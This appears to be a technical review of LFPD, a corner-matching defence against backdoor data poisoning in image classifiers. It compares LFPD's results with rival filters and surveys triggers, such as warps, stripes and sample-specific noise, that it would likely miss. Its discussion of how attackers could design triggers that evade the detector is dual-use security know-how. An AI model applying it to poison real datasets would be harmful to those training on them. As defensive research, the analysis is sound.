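| PIPD | 37.3% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 1.7% | 24.6% / 20.9% |
| FCT | 8.9% / 1.7% | 22.5% / 1.6% | 74.9% / 43.4% |
| Confusion Training | 92.3% / 0.9% | 47.1% / 31.3% | 78.6% / 33.9% |
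| LFPD | 93.2% / 0.1% | 92.7% / 4.8% | 91.3% / 6.3% |

LFPD reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Beatrix and CCA-UD flagged almost no images, so their rows show that fine-tuning by itself has very little effect. The large drops in attack success rate in LFPD's row must therefore come from unlearning the flagged images. PIPD and FCT also have some low attack success rates, but mostly because unlearning so many clean images ruined the network.

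### Why PIPD and FCT failed

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) introduced PIPD. The method relies on an earlier observation that a network often fits poisoned samples faster than clean ones, so the poisoned samples have low loss. PIPD treats the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It finds the individual features that differ most between these two sets, scores every training image on them and splits the images into two groups. It then adds the group it classifies as clean to its clean set and repeats the process, eight times in all.

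On CIFAR-10, PIPD found 99.95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones, averaged over seven attacks. But each attack poisoned at least 5% of the data. PIPD treats the 500 images with the lowest loss as poisoned. If only 0.3% of the data were poisoned, at most 150 of those images would be poisoned, and at least 70% would be clean.

That alone might not make the method fail. Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of this set with clean images, and PIPD still found more than 99.7% of the poison in each of five attacks. But those sets still held 100 poisoned images. If the loss gives no information about which images are poisoned, a set of 500 would contain only one or two poisoned images. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the loss is a poor guide when poison is this rare.

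PIPD also supports the last step of LFPD, because its repair step uses almost the same stopping rule. In a comparison using the same flagged images, the network's accuracy stayed high with PIPD's repair step but fell sharply with an older method that kept unlearning the images.

In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, Chen, Wu and Wang rotate and distort each training image and measure how far its learned features move. They call this measure feature consistency towards transformations (FCT). In an ordinary attack, the network classifies a poisoned image almost entirely by its trigger. Distorting the trigger breaks that link, so the image's features move back towards those of its original class, and they move farther than a clean image's features do.

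The FCT experiments used eight attacks, none with cover samples, and poisoned 10% of the data. Under those conditions, the defence completely stopped a blended Hello Kitty trigger. Cover samples make the network rely on the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so poisoned images should move less when FCT distorts them. The same kind of trigger defeated FCT in the LFPD test, where poison was also about 33 times rarer.

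### Where Confusion Training matches LFPD

Confusion Training was the only rival to match LFPD on any attack. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, designed it to make a network forget what ordinary images look like while still recognising the trigger:

1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data and one of clean images with random wrong labels. Give the wrong labels 19 times as much weight, and change them at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.
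3. Keep the half of the suspect images with the lowest loss, and train a new network on them in the same way. In later rounds, keep 20%, 4%, 2% and finally 1%.
4. Look for classes that seem to contain two different groups, and flag the images in those classes whose labels the last network still predicts.

None of the mislabelled images carries the trigger, so the wrong labels contradict only the link between a picture of an airplane and the label "airplane", not the link between the trigger and that label. If all 150 poisoned samples remain in the last round, they make up 30% of its 500 images, compared with 0.3% at the start.

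On TaCT, Confusion Training found all the poison without flagging a measurable share of clean images, slightly better than LFPD did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to TaCT's clearly visible trigger. Confusion Training did much worse on the other two attacks, whose training triggers are faint and incomplete.

A faint trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues had tested the same three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and got far better results, averaged over three runs.

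| Attack | Qi and colleagues' own test | LFPD paper |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 100% / 1.5% | 100% / 0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% / 3.5% | 78.6% / 58.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% / 2.8% | 66.0% / 28.1% |

Both tests poisoned 0.3% of the data. They used equal numbers of cover samples for TaCT and Adaptive-Patch, while Qi and colleagues used twice as many for Adaptive-Blend. So the amount of poison doesn't explain the gap.

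The network is a more likely cause. Qi and colleagues found that Confusion Training worked reliably on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, even after they tuned its settings for each network. They concluded that the method needs a network that is easy to train. They didn't try EfficientNetV2, and the LFPD test used the default settings.

The size of the clean set may also have contributed. Confusion Training normally uses 2,000 clean images. With only 250, it found 92.7% of the Adaptive-Blend samples with 21.4% false positives, and 84.3% of the Adaptive-Patch samples with 17.2% false positives. Those results are worse than those with 2,000 images but better than those in the LFPD paper.

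LFPD appears to have beaten a version of Confusion Training that was working badly. It would still have an advantage over the better version, whose false positive rate of 3.5% means discarding about 1,700 clean images to catch 144 poisoned ones. However, Confusion Training has its own rule for what to flag, while LFPD's low rates depend on a threshold that a defender couldn't have chosen by such a rule.

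### A threshold chosen with the answers

For each defence and attack, Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Calculating either rate requires knowing which images are poisoned, which is what a defender would use the detector to find out. If the data contain no poisoned images, the true positive rate is undefined and the rule gives no threshold.

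This doesn't undermine LFPD's ranking of the images. A detector that reaches a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate below 0.4% must have an AUROC of at least 0.996, whatever threshold the researchers report. But it is hard to find a suitable threshold without already knowing which images are poisoned.

A defender could set aside some clean images, score them, and choose a threshold that flags 1% of them. On CIFAR-10, that would flag about 500 clean training images along with the 150 poisoned ones, so 23% of the flags would be correct. Setting a stricter threshold would require more clean images, since a 0.3% rate is only three images in 1,000. These images should also be separate from those used to fit the Gaussians, because images used in the fit would look more typical than new clean images.

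Even with the ideal threshold, many of LFPD's flags were wrong. On TaCT, a false positive rate of 0.3% means about 150 clean images, as many as there were poisoned samples, so only about half of the flags were correct. The exact share depends on rounding. The table seems to cut off extra decimals, since 43 of 150 is 0.2867 but appears as 0.286, and 118 of 150 is 0.7867 but appears as 0.786. If so, the possible ranges are:

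| Attack | Clean images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 150 to 199 | 43% to 50% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0 to 49 | 75% to 100% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 100 to 149 | 50% to 60% |

The paper doesn't report which clean images LFPD flagged, but some or all of these false positives could be cover samples. There were 150 cover samples, and the pair term pulls them away from their own classes too. If the researchers counted them as clean, flagging every one would give a false positive rate of 0.3%, the same as the figure for TaCT. If the false positives were cover samples, a defender would lose little by removing them, and LFPD would be more precise than the table indicates.

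The threshold rule also makes some rivals look worse than they would in use. It weights one percentage point of the 150 poisoned samples the same as one percentage point of the nearly 50,000 clean images, so catching one more poisoned sample outweighs wrongly flagging up to 332 clean ones. For PIPD on Adaptive-Blend, the rule produced a threshold that flagged almost the entire dataset, which no defender would unlearn.

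One entry, Beatrix's result on Adaptive-Patch, doesn't fit the rule. Its rates give a score of −0.2 points, but the best threshold can't score below zero, because a threshold that flags nothing scores zero. Its true positive rate of 0.4% would also mean finding 0.6 of an image. This hardly affects the comparison, but it suggests an error in the table or in the description of the rule.

### The success on the blended trigger

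LFPD had its lowest false positive rate on Adaptive-Blend, which should have been the hardest attack for it. Under the earlier calculation, a trigger at the attack's usual 15% opacity almost never produces a match. Guo and colleagues do not explain the result.

The network may have separated the poison without much help from the matches. SPECTRE found almost none of the poison in the original test of the adaptive attacks, but it found 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend samples and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch samples when Qi and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18. They report that Adaptive-Blend's poison separates much more clearly in ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) than in a small version of ResNet-20 (270,000). EfficientNetV2 might separate it too.

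The failure of Beatrix and CCA-UD is some evidence against this, because they also look for differences in the learned features. But they found nothing in TaCT either, an attack that both SCAn and SPECTRE caught in the original test, so they may have worked badly with this network or these settings.

Enlarging the images could also have made the trigger easier to find, if the researchers added the trigger afterwards. Enlargement spreads each change in the photograph's brightness over about six pixels, so the step from one pixel to the next is about a sixth as large. The trigger's steps would have stayed sharp. At 15% opacity, they would be 0.15 of their original size, compared with 0.85 ÷ 6, or about 0.14, for equally strong steps in the photograph. The trigger's corners could then be strong enough to rank among the ten keypoints.

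Even if the method found the corners, they wouldn't match, because most of the difference between the windows would come from the two photographs. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers added the trigger before or after enlargement.

The enlargement also affects the other attacks. A 20-pixel window covers only about 3.3 original pixels on each side, or about 11 in total, so the 400 numbers in each descriptor contain little more information than those 11 pixels. In a photograph taken at 192 by 192 pixels, the same window would contain 400 separately recorded pixels. The results on CIFAR-10 are therefore a weak guide to how often windows in such photographs would match.

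Repeating the test with β at zero would settle this directly. If LFPD still found nearly all the poison, the network and the Gaussian detector would be responsible for the result. A second test could keep β at 0.5 but assign the similarity scores to random pairs of images, which would show whether the pair term works by matching triggers or by changing training in some more general way.

### What the test left out

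Many of the gaps in this experiment are common in papers on backdoor defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 such papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences. LFPD appeared in a six-page paper at a conference outside those nine, so the reviewed papers are a demanding standard for it.

| | LFPD | Papers in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | Most often three; about 73% rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10 |
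| Attacks | Three | Usually one to five |
| Rival defences | Five | Usually five or six |
| Attack designed with knowledge of the defence | No | About 58% |
| Link to code | No | About 80% |
| Running time | Not reported | About 5% report it |

The LFPD test included a nearly typical number of attacks and rival defenses. Its reliance on CIFAR-10 is also common, although Abad and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the 73% used any other datasets. Their own experiments show that results from a single dataset can be misleading. With default settings, META-SIFT left networks with an average accuracy of about 12% on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it kept accuracy at about 71% while reducing attack success to below 1%.

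The attacks in the LFPD test are called adaptive because they adapt to filters that use learned features, but none adapts to LFPD itself. An attacker who knew about the corner matching could choose a trigger with few corners, or one that looks different in each image. About two in five of the papers in the review also omit tests against attacks adapted to the defense being evaluated, but such a test is especially important for LFPD because the attacker controls what the trigger looks like.

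The published test also omits simpler attacks. Abad and colleagues found that defences that stop difficult attacks can fail against easier ones. One defence left BadNets with a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100. BadNets would be a particularly relevant test for LFPD because it has no cover samples to pull the poisoned images out of the target class.

The paper gives one figure for each result and doesn't mention repeated runs. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same attack. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. LFPD's consistent results on three attacks are reassuring, but they don't show how much each result would change with a different random start.

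The defences also weren't tuned equally. Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for every defence or tuning all of them with the same effort. In the LFPD test, the researchers used default settings for the other defences but chose LFPD's β from plots that showed which images were poisoned.

Other researchers have tested their defences more broadly. Qi and colleagues used 14 types of attack and four datasets, and repeated their main experiments three times. *FLARE* (2024), whose method combines unusual activity from all of a network's hidden layers, reports tests on 22 attacks.

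No experiment replaced the corner windows with SIFT descriptors, so the test can't show whether better matching would help. There also seems to be no published replication or follow-up. Without the code, anyone attempting one would have to guess several settings the paper leaves out, such as the batch size and the opacity of the blended trigger.

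## Triggers and datasets on which matching is likely to fail

The three attacks in the LFPD test all copy pieces of a fixed picture into the training images, so a matcher has something to find. Many other attacks don't copy pieces of a fixed picture, and no published experiment seems to have tried corner matching on any of them. One can only infer its results from how the matcher and the attacks work.

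*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, sorts triggers by how much of the image they change and by whether every poisoned image gets the same trigger. The second property matters more for matching. According to the survey, recent attacks tend to vary the trigger because defenders have learned to identify fixed ones, which makes matching less likely to work against newer attacks.

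How much a trigger changes an image is a poor guide to whether matching will detect it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) compared clean images with their triggered versions for ten attacks. WaNet and BppAttack changed the images little, while Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels, often changed them more. But a defender doesn't have the clean versions and has to compare different photographs. Two photographs can match because of a patch on 1% of their pixels, but may not match if the trigger is a faint change to every pixel.

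### Stripes, warps and coarser pixels

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes SIG, an attack that lays soft stripes over images and keeps their correct labels. If the stripes are vertical, brightness changes from left to right but not along a stripe, so on a plain background the smaller eigenvalue is zero everywhere. The matcher would therefore return only the photograph's own corners, and two striped images would score about the same as two clean ones. Even good matches would do little to help LFPD, because all the poisoned images belong to the target class and there are no cover samples to separate them from that class.

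*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps each image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran randomly shift the points of a 4 by 4 grid, interpolate smoothly between them, and apply the same warp to every poisoned image. The shifts average about half a pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically. They poisoned 10% of the training images this way and gave another 20% slightly different warps and correct labels, so that the network would respond only to the chosen warp. The attack succeeded on 99.55% of triggered CIFAR-10 test images. Human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch.

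A warped photograph of a frog still has the frog's corners, each moved by about three pixels after LFPD's enlargement. Two warped photographs have the same shifts but different corners, so their matching score should be about the same as before warping. SIFT would do no better, because it is designed to tolerate slight distortion.

For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the network, which would leave the victim with no dataset to filter. However, in a study of trigger design, Abad and colleagues included WaNet among attacks by someone who can change only part of the training data.

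*BppAttack* (2022) presents an attack that stores each pixel less precisely. Suppose it rounds every value to a multiple of 8. No pixel changes by more than 4 levels, so the Euclidean distance between a 20 by 20 pixel window and its original is at most √400 × 4 = 80, the same as if the photograph were brightened by 4 levels. The altered images share coarser pixel values, but no corner that a matcher could pair.

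An attacker may need more poison for these triggers than for a patch. Tajalli and colleagues measured these attack success rates on a ResNet-18 network with 0.3% of the training set poisoned:

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| WaNet | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the two subtler attacks succeeded 95.3% and 69.5% of the time with 2% of the training images poisoned. With 5% poisoned, WaNet succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four datasets. So at the low poisoning rate in the LFPD test, WaNet is still a serious threat on most datasets, but BppAttack is a serious threat on only some.

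### Plain and very small patches

A plain white square, one of the oldest triggers, might also go unmatched. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li et al., 2020) gives a typical example, a square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right of the image. The square is uniform inside, so its only corners are on its outline. The windows around them are mostly background and usually fail the ratio test.

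For their own comparison, Li and colleagues used a 20-by-20-pixel white square with a cross-line, on 224-by-224 images. If the lines cross in the middle, a window centred there contains the whole trigger and nothing else, so two copies would match exactly. Corner matching could therefore find a white square with a cross-line but miss a plain one.

By the earlier calculation, the patch must also be large enough to fill more than three quarters of a window. That is more than 300 pixels, or 0.8% of an image enlarged to 192 by 192. Abad and colleagues list published triggers ranging from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. A one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 becomes 36 pixels after LFPD's enlargement and fills 9% of a window. Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 only to 128 by 128, where a 3 by 3 sticker would fill at most 36% of a window.

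A defender could rely less on corners by taking windows at regular intervals across the whole image. Qi and colleagues report that image forensics researchers increasingly sample images this way, but that existing methods of this kind handle rotation, resizing and flipping poorly and are generally slow.

### Triggers made for one image

ISSBA, an attack by Li and colleagues, gives each poisoned image its own trigger. One network hides a short text, such as the name of the target class, in the image as faint noise, and a second network is trained to recover it. The noise depends on the image, so the pixel pattern differs from one poisoned image to the next even though the hidden text is the same. The attacker needs no control over training. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in their experiments.

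With sample-specific triggers, a matcher would probably return only the photograph's own corners. The formal definition doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that no two triggers be identical, so two triggers could differ at just one pixel. But any parts that two images shared would be faint, and a faint pattern rarely passes the ratio test, as with blended triggers. *BppAttack* points to an unnatural "black fog" in an example image from ISSBA. A person might notice this fog, but it is a soft dark area without corners for a matcher to detect.

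Learned features can work better here. SPECTRE removed every ISSBA sample in the CIFAR-10 comparison of adaptive attacks, and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also reports an effective defence against ISSBA.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, go further and train a generator to make the triggers different. For images x and x′ with patterns g(x) and g(x′), they add this penalty to the training loss:

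‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

The attacker trains with a penalty that is large when two different images receive similar patterns. The attacker also puts the pattern made for one image on another and trains the network to give the second image its correct label. The resulting CIFAR-10 network assigned 99.32% of images with their own pattern to the target class, but correctly classified 88.16% of images with a pattern made for another image.

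These patterns can have clear corners, but a corner in one image should usually have no counterpart in another. However, the penalty compares whole patterns, so two patterns could contain the same small shape in different places and still count as far apart. LFPD could match that shape because it ignores position. It is hard to know how often this happens without a test.

The borrowed patterns could also produce exact matches. Nguyen and Tran create them during training, but an attacker could use the same proportions to build a fixed dataset of 50,000 images, with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 carrying borrowed patterns. If the attacker borrowed from images at random, about 500 of the borrowed patterns would also appear on a poisoned image, and each would make one matching pair. With random batches of 128, two given images share a batch about once in 394 epochs, so fewer than a quarter of these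 pairs would share a batch during LFPD's 100 epochs. A search of all pairs would find them, but the pair term would hardly act on them.

### Poison with nothing to match

Some targeted attacks make small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the network later misclassifies one particular test image. The changes are computed separately for each image. If a poisoned image showed a dog, for example, the matcher might find the dog's corners but would find no features shared with the other poisoned images. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defence that uses learned features instead. The learned features of these poisoned images often lie near the class of the targeted test image, and not near other images with their own label.

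An attacker can also poison a dataset by changing only the labels. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (2024), which studies attacks on jointly trained models, gives the example of relabelling every dog in CIFAR-10 as a cat. The photographs are unaltered, so the matcher would return the same scores as before. LFPD's outlier detector might still flag the dogs, because it compares them with validation images that show cats, but the matching would not contribute to the detection.

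The same paper describes a backdoor triggered by a natural trait, green paint on a car, so the attacker edits no images. LFPD converts images to grey, which removes the one thing the triggered cars have in common. Keeping the colour would help only a little, because two green cars can have different shapes and backgrounds.

Many image-specific changes would be easier to find if the attacker made the mistake of leaving the original images in the training set alongside the altered copies. Each copy should then match its original at most of its corners, and finding the same frog labelled both "airplane" and "frog" would be strong evidence of tampering. But ISSBA and WaNet replace the original images, so they leave no such pairs. Even if the originals remain, LFPD's random batches would again bring each pair together too rarely to affect training much, and comparing all images directly would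 work better.

### One object in different photographs

A physical trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses, is the same object in every image, but its appearance varies. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) models such an attack by placing the object on a face at a chosen position and size. Changing only the position does not affect LFPD, but changing the size does, and real photographs also vary in angle and lighting.

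Small changes in size or rotation can spoil a comparison of raw windows. If one copy of a sticker is 10% larger, a detail ten pixels from the centre of the window moves by one pixel. If the sticker turns by 20 degrees, a detail in the corner of the window moves by nearly five pixels. Fine lines then no longer overlap. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where each original pixel is six pixels wide, the one-pixel shift would do little harm.

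A difference in lighting alone can make matching fail. If unrelated windows differ by about 60 grey levels per pixel, two otherwise identical copies of a sticker fail the ratio test once their brightness differs by 30 levels.

SIFT should find more of these matches. When He and colleagues added noise to an image, its SIFT keypoints moved slightly but stayed on corners and edges. This is only indirect evidence, because noise is different from a change of viewpoint. A flat note seen 30 degrees from head-on keeps 87% of its width, but at 60 degrees it keeps only half, and SIFT tolerates only slight distortion. Sunglasses are even harder to match, because their lenses have little detail apart from reflections and the windows around the frame include part of a different face each time.

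Abbasi and colleagues report that real objects such as stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes work as triggers in many conditions, but that placement, viewpoint and image quality affect how well they work. Photographs in which the object is too distorted to match may therefore also be less useful to the attacker for planting the backdoor.

The table compares these cases with the three attacks for which there are measurements.

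| Poison | What the altered images have in common | Likely result of matching | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | Some or all of a fixed picture | LFPD as a whole found all the poison; the contribution of matching is unknown | Measured |
| Soft stripes (SIG) | The stripes | The photographs' own corners | Inferred |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | Small shifts of existing pixels | The photographs' own corners | Inferred |
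| Coarser pixel values (BppAttack) | The rounding | Almost the same scores as before | Inferred |
| Plain white square | The square | Corners whose windows are mostly background | Inferred |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | The text, but not its pixels | The photographs' own corners | Inferred |
| Generated patterns (input-aware) | Little, by design | Few matches, apart from borrowed patterns | Inferred |
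| Small changes with correct labels | Nothing | The same scores as for clean images | Inferred |
| Changed labels only | No added pattern | The same scores as before | Inferred |
| Green cars | A colour | Grey conversion removes it | Inferred |
| Physical object | The object, in varying views | Few matches with raw windows, more with SIFT | Inferred |

### Harmless repetition

Matching can also fail by linking clean images. A watermark or date stamp has sharp corners and may appear in many photographs. If it links images from different classes, LFPD pulls them towards each other and out of their own classes, as it does with poisoned and cover samples. It may then flag the clean images as outliers.

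The similarity cut-off is supposed to prevent this, but it can account for a watermark only if at least one validation image in each of the two classes has that watermark. The table assumes 50 validation images per class and a watermark spread evenly across the CIFAR-10 classes.

| Share of images with the watermark | Number in the training set | Chance that the cut-off for two given classes reflects it |
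|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.2% |

The cut-off therefore works well only when the repetition is common. If 1% of the images (500) had the watermark, the cut-off would protect only about seven of the 45 pairs of classes. The watermarked images would outnumber the 300 triggered images in the LFPD test.

Raising the cut-off to absorb a watermark also makes LFPD miss triggers that produce few matches. If the watermark produces six matches, the cut-off rises to 0.6, and LFPD misses any trigger that produces six or fewer. Date stamps make the cut-off less predictable, because two photographs from the same day have more digits in common than two from different years. A single pair of validation images with the same date could raise the cut-off so high that few triggers would exceed it.

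Other repetition occurs mostly within a class, where Guo and colleagues define no cut-off. A manufacturer's badge appears mainly on cars, and near-copies of a photograph usually have the same label. If LFPD counts these matches, it pulls images of one class together, which should do little damage. But the birthday-cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M suggest that repetition within a class can harm the model.

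The cut-off can't account for near-copies with different labels, because their score depends on one particular photograph and the validation set is unlikely to contain both copies. LFPD may flag one or both. This is a false alarm if the defender is looking only for poison, but at least one of the labels may well be wrong, so a person should probably check them anyway.

Traffic signs of the same type are designed to look alike. The German dataset that Nguyen and Tran used for WaNet has 39,252 training images in 43 classes, or about 913 per class. If the classes were equal in size, nearly 18 million pairs would show the same sign, about 400 times the number of pairs among 300 triggered images. Signs for different speed limits also share a red ring and often a zero. Validation images would include these features, so the cut-off could account for them, but it would have to be higher than for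 classes that look nothing alike.

This repetition could also help the defender. A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" should match clean stop signs at the letters, and clean speed limit signs have no such letters to raise the cut-off. A batch of 128 would contain about three stop signs on average, and each would pull the poisoned image towards its true class, whether or not the trigger matched. This would work even against WaNet if the attacker changed the labels. However, it depends on matching signs photographed in different conditions, which might require SIFT.

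### Small and plain images

In a nearly blank image, the positions of LFPD's ten keypoints depend on noise. A visible trigger can be easier to find in such an image, because there are few other strong features for LFPD to select instead of the trigger's corners. Without a trigger, the matches depend on how the blank area is lit.

LFPD can match windows of plain sky that have only their brightness in common. Consider two photographs of sky in which random noise has a standard deviation of 2 levels. If the skies have the same uniform brightness, any two windows are about 57 apart, so the nearest and second-nearest distances are almost equal and LFPD rejects the match. But if both skies fade gradually from dark to light, the nearest window might have the same brightness and the next might be 10 levels brighter. Their distances are about 57 and 208, a ratio of 0.27, so LFPD accepts the match.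 Airplanes, birds and ships often appear against sky, so the validation images would probably raise the cut-offs for those classes, and a trigger would then need more matches to exceed them.

SIFT discards low-contrast keypoints, which avoids many of these matches but may leave too few keypoints to compare. With the SIFT-based similarity measure described earlier, one chance match between two images with two keypoints each gives a score of 0.5. A defender would need to set a minimum number of keypoints and use another method for images with fewer.

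Image size matters for the same reason. At the density Lowe reported, an image of 64 by 64 pixels would have about 33 SIFT keypoints and one of 224 by 224 about 400, compared with eight for a CIFAR-10 image. The descriptor is also large relative to a small image. According to He and colleagues, it covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. A sticker of 3 by 3 pixels would fill less than 4% of that patch, so most of the descriptor would describe the background.

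### Missing and false keypoints

A forger can remove keypoints from an image or add false ones. *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (2014) presents three detectors of keypoint removal. Textured areas should normally contain many keypoints, so the detectors look for ones where keypoints are absent or unusually distributed. The study also tested the detectors on images with false keypoints added to hide the removal. In a practical test, the study's forgeries evaded detectors based on SIFT matching, but the new detectors exposed them.

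LFPD could not run such a check on its ten keypoints, because most textured areas of a normal photograph contain none of the ten strongest corners. A defender would have to extract all the keypoints, and images as small as those in CIFAR-10 may have too few to tell an unusual distribution from a normal one.

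## Local features compared with learned features from outside the dataset

Cover samples can't affect corners or SIFT descriptors, which involve no training, or a network already trained on other data. A defender who distrusts the suspect model's own features, which Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE rely on, can therefore use hand-designed local features or an outside network. An outside network can also recognise what an image shows, which helps find wrong labels. No published experiment seems to compare the two options on the same poisoned dataset.

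### Checking labels against an outside network

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed an early filter of this kind in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a network on clean data, used it to compute the features of every suspect image, and found each image's *k* nearest neighbours. Their filter removes an image unless its label is the most common among those neighbours.

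The filter was tested on attacks that use no trigger and keep the correct labels. The attacker alters pictures of frogs until their features lie near those of one particular airplane, where airplanes outnumber the frogs in the filter's vote. With *k* at 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. In a test on a much smaller set of about 500 images, with *k* at 50, it removed all 510 poisoned images (102 separate groups of five) and 4.3% of the clean ones.

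If *k* is more than twice the size of a tight group of poisoned images, their label can't have a majority among the neighbours. It could still be the most common label if the other neighbours were spread over several classes, but Peri and colleagues found that the neighbours usually came from only two classes. They recommend setting *k* to one to two times the number of images in a class, or 5,000 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

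Han and colleagues got much worse results from the same filter. In nine attack settings on CIFAR-10, it found on average between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned images. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8, 16 or 22 levels, and the filter found more poison as this limit rose. For one attack, it found 13% of the poisoned images at the lowest limit, 35% at the middle one and 44% at the highest. Smaller changes probably leave an image's features closer to those of its own class, so the vote keeps the image.

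They also argue that the vote offers no advantage when the attacker changes labels. That seems too pessimistic for the attacks in the LFPD test, where only 0.3% of the labels were wrong. A frog labelled "airplane" should still have the features of a frog in an outside network, and nearly all of its neighbours would be labelled "frog".

CLIP can check a label without any neighbours, because it compares images directly with class names. The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, called CGD, works as follows:

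1. Train a network on the suspect data and, after five epochs, record its loss on each image's label.
2. Record CLIP's loss on the same labels.
3. Treat an image as poisoned if it is among the 10% with the highest CLIP loss or the 10% with the lowest network loss.
4. Treat it as clean if it is outside the highest 20% for CLIP and the lowest 20% for the network.
5. Fine-tune the network to learn the clean images' labels, unlearn the poisoned images' labels, and move its predictions for the poisoned images towards CLIP's.

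A high CLIP loss suggests that the label was changed, while a low network loss suggests that the image is correctly labelled but contains a trigger, because the trigger makes the label unusually easy to learn.

Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, CGD reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Several of these attacks leave little or nothing for a corner matcher to find:

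| Attack | Change to the images | Success rate without a defence | After CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warp | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| BppAttack | Coarser pixel values | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Input-aware | Generated patterns | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| SIG | Soft stripes | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| FLIP | None, only labels | 99.2% | 0.5% |

The poisoning rate was 5%, or 50% for SIG, presumably measured within the target class. These results were also obtained after repair, and much of the success came from CLIP's guidance during fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the learning and unlearning but did not train the model towards CLIP's predictions, the average success rate was 53.5%.

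CGD would be an imprecise filter for rare poison. Its fixed percentages always mark at least 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images as poisoned. If only 150 were poisoned, at least 97% of the marked images would be clean. CGD gives unlearning a weight of only 0.025, which may be why marking so many clean images does little harm to accuracy.

CGD also depends on how well CLIP recognises the classes. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, CLIP was right 13.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. BppAttack still succeeded every time after the defence. CGD reduced the success rate of a blended trigger to 0.1% on the same dataset, because the suspect network's losses were enough to expose it. CLIP was right on only 32.6% of German traffic signs, but that was enough for CGD to reduce BppAttack's success rate to 0.7%.

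### Using a few verified examples

SAGE, the filter from Han and colleagues, evaluates images by their similarity to verified examples and doesn't compare labels. Its features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and shares no images with CIFAR-10.

Each training step uses 800 images in four groups, with two images per class in each group. Each group takes a turn as the reference, and the network predicts the label of every other image by a vote among the reference images, weighted by their similarity to it. Training corrects the network's mistakes, which brings images of the same class closer together, as the vote used for filtering requires. To filter a dataset, SAGE keeps the network fixed and uses the verified images as the reference.

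The CIFAR-10 experiment used 22 verified images, of which 20 were clean (two from each class) and two were poisoned. Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, an image must be more similar to the poisoned pair than to the clean images for SAGE to flag it. If *s* is the difference in similarity and τ is the scale of the weights, SAGE flags the image when e^(τ*s*) is at least 10, so *s* must be at least 2.3/τ. The paper gives τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another for what appear to be the same settings. The required difference would be 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, on a scale where similarity runs from −1 to 1.

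Against the three attacks without triggers, SAGE found nearly all the poisoned images, but between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

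It was less successful against backdoors. The researchers tested four attacks that keep the correct labels, each with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned:

| Trigger | Without a defence | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern (Narcissus) | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Patch | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Blended picture | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Stripes | 93.7% | 34.0% |

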